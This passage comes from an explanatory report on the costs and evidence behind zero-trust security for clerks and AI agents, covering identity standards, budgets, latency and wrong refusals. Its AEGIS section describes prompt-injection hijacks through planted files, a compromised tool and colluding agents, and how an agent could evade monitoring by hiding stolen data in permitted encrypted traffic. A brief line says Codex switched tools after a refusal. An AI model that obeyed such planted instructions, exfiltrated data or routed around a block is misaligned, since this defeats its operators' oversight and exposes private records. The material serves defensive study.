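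Human approval works only if the person considers the request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them automatically. If the clerk had to approve each of 40 records a day, she would probably stop reading the requests within a week. She would be more likely to notice something wrong if she were asked only when the agent wanted to send a file outside the office.

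### Agents that sign their requests

A public website can't issue identities to everyone who visits. Rose and colleagues say that zero-trust principles don't directly apply to anonymous public pages, because the owner has no control over visitors' computers and doesn't ask for credentials.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, offers a partial substitute. An agent's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature using the public key. Any agent can copy Chrome's user-agent string, but it can't produce another operator's signature without that operator's private key.

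The method identifies only agents that sign their requests, and an operator that expects a site to block its agent has a reason not to sign. A missing signature is very weak evidence of an agent, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests either. A shop could use signatures to admit agents it has approved, but it would still need clues such as typing and pointer movement to find the unapproved ones.

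### NIST's agent-identity project

NIST is still working out how these pieces should fit together. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to test existing standards on agents inside organisations. The project would cover how to identify agents, grant them permissions, link them to users, log their actions and track where their data came from. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project won't immediately help a shop that wants to manage visiting agents.

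The proposal raises the question of how to set least privilege for an agent, such as the general assistant, whose actions may not be fully predictable. It doesn't claim to have an answer.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) received more than 600 formal responses to its request for comments on agent identity, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. The centre has published a summary of the comments and a collection of resources online. It is still asking for comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). It plans to build a demonstration and publish a practical guide, but has no results yet.

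### A prototype that checks actions against the task

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check what an authorised agent does after it gains access. They designed it for high-performance computers, the large shared machines that scientists use for simulations and data analysis. An agent on these machines usually inherits all of its user's access, including access to files from unrelated projects.

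Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that lists the files, tools and network addresses its task permits and limits how much data it may read or send. A program in the machine's operating system records the agent's file access, connections and commands. It reports these every second to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its file access, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

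Li and colleagues tested four ways to hijack an agent or misuse several together:

- They planted instructions in a shared data file.
- They left instructions in a temporary folder that several users' jobs share.
- They had a compromised tool return hidden instructions.
- They had one agent store sensitive data for another to collect and send out.

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. That figure mostly reflects the test design. The researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period, so the next report came half a second later. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds.

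The attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS caught them. This is very little compared with a scientific dataset but enough to contain a password or a home address. AEGIS limits what follows the first harmful action but doesn't prevent that action.

In separate controlled tests, Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with simpler defences. Analysis of each agent's behaviour missed all four attacks, because each agent's activity looked plausible by itself. Network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four. The results support checking actions against a task, but the researchers built the simpler defences themselves, so commercial versions might have done better.

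In the same tests, detection depended heavily on the profile. When AEGIS checked only which files an agent opened, it caught none of the attacks. Without a list of known injection patterns, it detected three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. Its need for that list is an important exception, because Li and colleagues present AEGIS mainly as an alternative to looking for known attacks.

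AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but a system that wrongly flags up to about 7% of such actions could plausibly produce the same result. That leaves far too much uncertainty for a computer where agents take thousands of actions a day. The detection trials also ran on a single machine.

A larger limitation is that every attack broke a written rule, for example by opening a prohibited file or connecting to an unlisted address. Li and colleagues are particularly worried about agents that hide stolen data in their ordinary, encrypted messages to a language model. If a hijacked agent sent only data it was allowed to read, to an address it was allowed to use, and stayed under its limit, AEGIS would report nothing. The researchers accept that anything the profile does not forbid is not a violation.

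### Does zero trust reduce breaches?

The argument about reach is mostly arithmetic, and it holds wherever an organisation enforces narrow access. But there is only poor evidence on whether organisations that adopt zero trust suffer less harm in practice.

In *Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks*, Menard, Reyes and Bateman analysed 9,477 incidents, nearly all from 2014 or later, from Verizon's public breach database. For each incident, they listed the attack techniques it could have involved, based on its description, and the types of defence that counter each technique. They then linked those defences to zero-trust principles using a scheme from F5, a security vendor.

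They tested whether techniques countered by each type of defence appeared more or less often in the database. The percentages below come from converting their regression estimates.

| Type of defence | 200 rarer techniques | 92 more common techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening systems, including least privilege | No clear difference | 26% fewer appearances |
| Isolating parts of a network | No clear difference | 16% fewer |
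| Removing intruders | 38% fewer | No clear difference |
| Decoys | 69% more | 27% more |
| Detection | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Menard and colleagues describe the results as mixed and conclude that detection needs the most improvement. But the study can't show whether zero trust works, because it has no data on which organisations had adopted it. An attack technique may be rare because defenders isolate their networks well, or because it is difficult and attackers have easier options. The study's evidence that isolation prevents breaches is only as good as its evidence that decoys cause them, which few people would believe.

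The researchers also left out 62 techniques because they appeared far more often than the rest. Each was linked to at least 7,100 incidents, about three quarters of the total, so the analysis omits the techniques that matter most in this database. The paper also seems to contain a reporting error. It gives the same intercept (the starting value of the regression) for both groups of techniques, and that value is far too low for the more common group.

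A second estimate, from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, is that wide use of zero trust could have prevented or reduced up to 31% of the incidents in the broker's records from 2017 to 2023. It appears in Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025). Zscaler commissioned the research and sells zero-trust products.

Marsh McLennan searched incident descriptions for keywords associated with attacks that zero trust should stop. It used a strict and a generous set of keywords to produce a lower and an upper estimate, but Zscaler published only the upper one, 31%. Another 23% of incidents were of a kind that zero trust would not have helped with, and the remaining 46% had too little detail to classify. The true share could therefore be higher than 31%, and would be 77% if every unclassified incident were preventable.

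A keyword can identify a type of attack but can't show what would have happened at a particular company if it had used zero trust. Many of the victims may already have used some form of it, and the study didn't include a check for this. Zscaler still says that organisations with properly implemented zero trust "tend to have fewer cyber incidents". Supporting that claim would require comparing organisations that have zero trust with organisations that don't.

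Zscaler also applies the 31% to the estimated worldwide cost of cyber incidents, $1.5 trillion a year, and concludes that zero trust could save $465 billion of it. This assumes that preventable incidents cost as much on average as the others and that zero trust would eliminate their whole cost. The share of preventable incidents also varies greatly by company size. It was negligible for companies with less than $50 million in revenue, so even this favourable estimate gives small companies little reason to buy zero trust.

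IBM's annual study of breach costs has reported lower average costs at organisations that had adopted zero trust than at those that hadn't. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the comparison can't show whether zero trust makes breaches less common. IBM also sells security products and services.

Even the difference in breach costs may come from other things that adopters of zero trust do well. Suppose zero trust has no effect on these costs, and a breach costs $3 million at a company with a strong security team and $5 million elsewhere. If 80% of adopters have such a team but only 30% of other companies do, the average breach will cost $3.4 million among adopters and $4.4 million among the rest. A survey would show that breaches cost adopters $1 million less on average, although the whole difference would come from their security teams.

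## What does zero trust cost in money, delay and lost work?

Money is the best-documented cost of zero trust, at about $476 per user per year in one US government department's budget. The delay is negligible for a person who opens a few dozen records a day, but it can add minutes or hours to an agent's work. Organisations publish very little about how much working time people lose when the system wrongly refuses a request or stops working. In the records office, this lost time could cost almost as much as the technology.

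### A budget of $476 per user

In its *Justice Information Sharing Technology FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the Department of Justice asks Congress for an extra $44.3 million for zero trust on its unclassified systems in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. This would bring the base of $31.9 million to $76.2 million, which is $476 for each of about 160,000 users, or $277 for each of about 275,000 computers, servers and phones.

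| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing base: 25 staff | $8.5 million |
| Existing base: everything else | $23.4 million |
| Increase: software | $36.1 million |
| Increase: contract labour | $8.2 million |

Software accounts for 81% of the increase, much of it for licences that the department has to keep renewing. The department expects costs to keep rising after 2027, by $2.4 million in 2028 according to one of its tables and by $3.3 million according to another.

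The department says that without the extra money it would have to cancel the licences for its central identity provider, which handles logins for many applications, and move those applications back to their previous logins. It would also have to abandon its network broker, which connects users and devices only to specific applications, and return to virtual private networks with much coarser controls. It might also have to remove the software that looks for attacks on its 275,000 devices.

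The department's warning has a precedent, because Congress cut this fund by $108 million in fiscal 2024 and the department says it then had to reduce the labour spent on the identity project. But the department is asking for money, so it has an obvious reason to make the consequences of a refusal sound severe.

The threatened device software also shows why zero trust is hard to price on its own. Software that looks for attacks on a laptop is a form of detection, which the department would want under any design, so in that respect $476 overstates the cost of zero trust.

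It is too low in other respects. It excludes national security systems, for which the department requests a separate $66.1 million, nearly all of it for software. Most of that looks like a one-time purchase, because the department expects the cost to fall by $51.2 million in 2028. This second request excludes the FBI's national security systems. The figures come from a central fund, so they presumably also omit what the department's agencies spend from their own budgets, the time their staff take to adapt old applications, and any work that users lose.

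At the same rate, the records office would pay $476,000 a year for its 1,000 clerks. It could easily pay more per person, since a small organisation spreads its fixed costs over fewer users. Suppose zero trust removed 31% of the office's expected losses, in line with Marsh McLennan's upper estimate for incidents. It would pay for itself only if the office expected to lose more than about $1.5 million a year without it. An office that holds the addresses of protected witnesses might reasonably buy it anyway, because the harm from a leak would not be mainly financial.

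### What the Pentagon has asked for

The Pentagon requested $977.1 million for its transition to zero trust in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Overview* (2024) of its budget request. Actual spending may have been different. The request made up about 13% of the $7.4 billion sought for cybersecurity. The year before, the Pentagon had requested $890 million for zero trust, according to GovWin's *Defense FY 2024 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Outlook*.

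The 2025 request lists a separate $299.4 million for modernising identity and access management. Zero trust also depends on that work, so a fair total is probably closer to $1.3 billion.

Two summaries of later Pentagon budget requests give no separate amount for zero trust, so outsiders can't easily tell from them whether spending on it is rising as the Pentagon's deadline approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) reports $9.1 billion for cybersecurity in fiscal 2026. The *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's second name since September 2025, requests $20.5 billion for all cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027 and names zero trust as one purpose of that money.

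### How much is in place

The Pentagon's agencies and military services are supposed to achieve 91 outcomes that make up a minimum "target level" of zero trust by September 30, 2027, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. In February 2025, nearly half the time between the strategy's release and the deadline had passed, but the Pentagon had completed only 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. That figure is less alarming if many of the remaining activities were nearly finished, but it counts only completed ones.

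Auditors also found gaps in the planning. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) examined 11 of 45 plans from parts of the Pentagon and found that seven contained everything the law required. One of the other four organisations had not submitted a plan. Some officials said they had to find out what equipment they owned before they could plan how to protect it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) that 4 of 24 major Pentagon business systems had no plan to adopt zero trust by the deadline.

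The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* cites other problems that have little to do with technology: slow decision-making and the lack of clear criteria for when an activity counts as complete. Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that in November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, the Pentagon's IT agency was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a shared identity system. The agency calls such a system the critical first layer of its zero-trust design.

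*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, December 3, 2026) covers a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. Experts concluded that zero trust keeps changing and that an organisation never finishes implementing it. A breach does not establish that zero trust failed, since the relevant controls may have been missing, or may have worked and limited the damage.

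Civilian agencies are also behind. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, found that only five of 22 agencies had addressed all the selected federal guidance on planning for zero trust. The agencies' reasons included limited staffing and funding. The headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, overstates this finding. GAO assessed the agencies' plans, and an agency's actual controls may be stronger or weaker than its plan suggests.

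Bracken reports that agencies were supposed to record how far zero trust had progressed on each of their most important systems. Thirteen agencies had done so for all of these systems, six for some, and three for none.

GAO also told several agencies, including the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, to identify more completely who and what operates on their networks. An agency can't write a narrow access rule for an automated agent it doesn't know about.

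Private organisations don't appear to be much further along. In a Gartner survey of 303 security leaders, published in April 2024, 63% said their organisations had fully or partly adopted a zero-trust strategy. Most of these leaders said the strategy covered half or less of their systems, and they expected it to reduce overall risk by a quarter or less. They were assessing programmes they run themselves, so their estimates might be too high. Their answers still suggest that a company can truthfully claim to have adopted zero trust while an intruder can move freely through half its network.

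### Twenty milliseconds, 20,000 times

Zero trust adds delay because a request has to wait while the system checks it, and because the programs involved have to encrypt their traffic and prove their identity to each other.

Many companies handle this encryption with a service mesh, software that manages the connections between an organisation's programs. *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks* (Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2024) measured how much response times increased when encryption and identity checks were required at both ends of each connection. Under a heavy load, they rose by 8% with the best product and by 166% with the worst, partly because some products switch on extra features by default. A buyer can therefore learn little from a general claim about how much encryption slows connections. These percentages apply to exchanges inside one cluster of machines, which usually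 take only a few milliseconds, so a person would not notice even the largest increase.

A stricter design uses attested connections, in which a machine also has to prove what software it is running before the other side accepts any data. Such a connection takes about 150 to 250 milliseconds to open, then carries data at a rate within 5% of normal. The slowdown therefore depends almost entirely on how often programs open new connections.

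Suppose the records office adds a 20-millisecond policy check to every request and uses attested connections that take 200 milliseconds to open. The table compares a clerk who opens 40 records a day with an agent that makes 20,000 calls, one after another.

| Added step | Clerk, 40 look-ups | Agent, 20,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check on every request | 0.8 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
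| New attested connection for every request | 8 seconds | 67 minutes |
| One attested connection for the whole session | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The office would do best to open one attested connection and still run the policy check on every request it carries. The agent would then lose just under seven minutes. Attestation only shows what software was running when the connection opened, so the office would want to repeat it during a long session. Repeating it every ten minutes would add about a second per hour.

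The seven-minute delay matters less when the agent itself is slow. A simple script that needs 100 milliseconds per call would take 33 minutes without the checks and 20% longer with them. An AI agent whose language model takes two seconds to choose each step would take about 11 hours without the checks, which would add only 1%. Agents can shorten the wait by making several calls at once, but the office's policy engine then has to perform the same number of checks in less time and may need more servers.

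The delay also slows a thief. The agent that could copy the whole archive in under six hours would need almost 17 if each record took 20 milliseconds longer and it copied them one at a time. An office shouldn't rely on this delay, because an agent can send many requests in parallel unless the office limits how many it accepts.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware can then sign a statement of which program ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of this for an AI agent on an Amazon cloud server. They ran the agent inside the protected area with a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and answers, so that a user could confirm the guardrail had processed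 an answer.

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected area | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer, in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answer, in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to the intermediary programs that carry traffic in and out of the protected area. Producing each signed statement added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could verify one in 5 milliseconds. The exact percentages are uncertain because response times varied widely. For the answers with the 38% increase, response times in the protected area had a standard deviation of 1.66 seconds, about twice the 0.78 seconds that the protection appeared to add.

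The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the small server that the agent could otherwise have used. Over a year of continuous use, it would cost $1,682 instead of $91. If an office gave each of its agents a server like this, it would pay more than three times as much per agent as the Justice Department's total per user.

The ratio of 18.5 mostly reflects the size of the server. Everything in the protected area, including its own copy of the operating system's core, has to fit in memory, so Jin and colleagues needed to rent a larger server. A company that already needs a server of that size would see a much smaller increase, and a company that can fit several agents on the server could split the cost among them.

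*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower overhead, under 20%, for a protected system that stores information for AI agents to share. The team tested it with 10,000 documents and 50,000 emails. The two results don't conflict, because the main version of this system protects a whole virtual machine and the workload was different. Two members of the team work for Supermem AI, a company whose name suggests an interest in such systems.

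A signed statement proves only which program ran, and that program can make mistakes. A company that pays for protected hardware can prove to its customers that it ran the safety guardrail Jin and colleagues tested, but that guardrail identified only 54% of the unsafe examples in their tests.

### Forty wrong refusals a day

A policy that refuses harmful requests will also refuse some legitimate ones. A clerk may need a colleague's case because the colleague is ill, or the case system may be slow to record a new assignment. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 0.1% of its 40,000 daily look-ups, or 40 a day. If each refusal takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time and five of a supervisor's, the office loses ten hours of work a day, or 2,500 hours over a year of 250 working days. At $40 an hour, this comes to $100,000 a year, about a fifth of what the office would pay for the technology at the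 Justice Department's rate.

Some staff will also be refused more often than others. A clerk who covers for absent colleagues might be refused several times in a morning, while one who handles the same kind of case every day may never be. As with behavioural detectors and screen readers, the average rate can be low even if a few people are refused often.

Delays can also do harm that hours of labour don't measure. If a police officer urgently needs an address and the system refuses to open the record, a ten-minute wait could have very serious consequences. Offices with urgent work therefore often want an emergency override. An agent using the clerk's account could also type a reason for the override, so the office might require a second person's approval. Someone would then have to be available at all hours, and 40 mostly legitimate requests a day could easily cause the consent fatigue described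 earlier.

Agents need a much lower rate of wrong refusals than people do, because they make so many requests per task. If refusals are independent and a task fails when any of its requests is refused, then

share of tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate)^(requests per task)

At a refusal rate of 0.1%, an agent completes a 100-request task 90% of the time, but a 1,000-request task only 37% of the time. An agent that makes 20,000 requests would almost never finish. To complete 99% of 1,000-request tasks, the office would need a refusal rate of about 1 in 100,000.

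Real agents do better than this if they can skip a refused record and report it afterwards. But switching tools after a refusal, as Codex did in the Sophos data, can be worse than stopping, because one mistaken refusal can then also cause a false alarm.

Wrong refusals could be one of the largest burdens of zero trust, but there is little evidence on them. The Justice Department's request doesn't estimate them, and the Pentagon's budget figures and the audits described above don't measure them. An organisation could estimate them fairly easily by counting how many refusals its staff later overturn. This would miss people who gave up or got round the rule by borrowing a colleague's login. Agents would need a separate count because they may never complain.

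### Keeping the rules current

Narrow access requires more upkeep than wide access. If every clerk can open every record, the office has one rule to maintain. If each clerk may open only the 40 cases assigned that day, the office has to grant 40,000 permissions every morning and withdraw them every evening. Nobody could do this by hand, so the access system has to read the assignments from the case system. An error in the case system, which used to be a minor nuisance, can then stop people from working.

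Rules for agents may go out of date as quickly as their baselines do. Suppose the office runs 200 agents, each with a list of the files, tools and addresses it may use, as in the AEGIS prototype. If each list needs an hour's review a month, the office must pay for 200 hours of skilled work a month, more than one full-time employee works. It could save money by reviewing the lists less often or making them broader. Broader lists would also cause fewer wrong refusals, but they would protect the office less.

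Older systems add to the cost. Many check a password once and then let the user do anything, and the programmers who wrote them may have left. In a survey of US federal agencies reported by Security Magazine, 58% of respondents named rebuilding or replacing old infrastructure as one of the main challenges of zero trust, and 48% thought their agencies had too few expert IT staff. An organisation can sometimes put a gateway in front of an old application instead of replacing it, but a gateway alone doesn't limit what an agent can do inside the application.

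The problem is worse for the machinery and weapons that military computers control. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had not finished its zero-trust policies for these systems because officials were still looking for workable designs. A presentation by the Department of War (2025) tentatively sets fiscal 2030 for bringing such machinery to the target level. The department expects even ordinary IT systems to reach the more demanding "advanced level" only in fiscal 2032.

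### When the checkpoint fails

If every request has to pass a central check, a failure of that check can stop all work. Suppose a look-up depends on an identity provider, a device check and a policy engine, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available at once about 99.7% of the time. In a year with 2,000 working hours, the office would be unable to open records for six of them. With 1,000 clerks, that is 6,000 hours of lost work, more than twice the hours lost to wrong refusals. At $40 an hour, those 6,000 hours cost $240,000, which brings the total for both kinds of lost work to $340,000.

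The office could set its gateway to allow all requests when the policy engine doesn't answer. People could then keep working, but an attacker who disabled the engine would face no checks. A better compromise might be for the gateway to keep a list of the records already assigned to each clerk that day, let clerks open those, and refuse all other requests until the engine is working again.

Cloudflare had a failure of this kind on November 18, 2025. The company traced it to its bot-management system, which scores how likely each visitor is to be automated and regularly receives a file listing the features it should use. Cloudflare changed some database permissions as part of work to control access in more detail. A database query then returned duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size and pushed it over a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic. That software crashed,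 and visitors to many websites got error messages.

Traffic through Cloudflare started failing at about 11:20 UTC and was largely flowing again by 14:30, although some problems lasted until just after 17:00. A change meant to tighten access had caused a list of clues for recognising bots to block a great many people. Cloudflare at first suspected an attack, but no attacker was involved.

Some customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's scores normally run from 1, meaning the visitor is certainly automated, to 99, and zero means the system computed no score. But customers' rules act on any score below a chosen threshold, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. A site that only recorded the scores would have had misleading logs but no loss of service. This is an argument for blocking automatically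 only where the harm from a bot clearly exceeds the harm from an outage.

The outage also affected Cloudflare's zero-trust product, Access, which checks employees before they reach their company's applications. Most people who tried to log in early in the outage could not, but those who had already logged in could continue. Longer sessions would have kept more people working that day. They would also give anyone who steals a session more time to use it, so an organisation has to weigh rare outages against rare thefts when it decides how often to check.

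The Justice Department's plan creates a similar dependence, on a single identity provider. This has advantages over many separate logins, because the department can cancel a stolen account in one place and has one set of logs to examine. But if the provider fails, or the department can't pay for the licences, many applications simultaneously lose their normal way of admitting users.

### Large fleets of agents

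Budgets based on the number of human users may soon be a poor guide to cost. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, such as server accounts and the credentials of automated programs, which found 144 of them for every human identity. At that ratio, the records office would have 144,000 to manage. Most would belong to ordinary software and many would rarely be active, but each would still need an owner, a set of permissions and an expiry date.

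Active agents also need far more checks than people. If the office ran 200 agents and each made 20,000 calls a day, its policy engine would make 4 million decisions a day, a hundred times as many as for the clerks' look-ups. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 140 a second, which modern servers can handle easily if each decision is simple. Logging one kilobyte per decision would take up about four gigabytes a day.

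More demanding checks would take more machine time or money. If every call required a new signed statement from protected hardware, the agents would spend roughly 110 hours of machine time a day producing these statements, at Jin and colleagues' rate of about 100 milliseconds each. If a language model had to judge whether each action served the user's request, this would cost $4,000 a day at a tenth of a cent per judgement. Over 250 working days that is about $1 million, more than twice what the office would pay for zero trust at the Justice Department's rate per user. The office could reduce this cost by using such judgements only for actions that send data out or change something.

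These are estimates for an invented office, and nobody appears to have published the measured cost of verifying a large fleet of agents in daily use. Otsuka and colleagues list "operational sustainability" among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. Jin and colleagues timed one agent on one server, and the AEGIS team ran its detection trials on a single machine. Neither experiment could test what happens when thousands of agents request credentials at once, or when one agent starts dozens of others that each need their own permissions.
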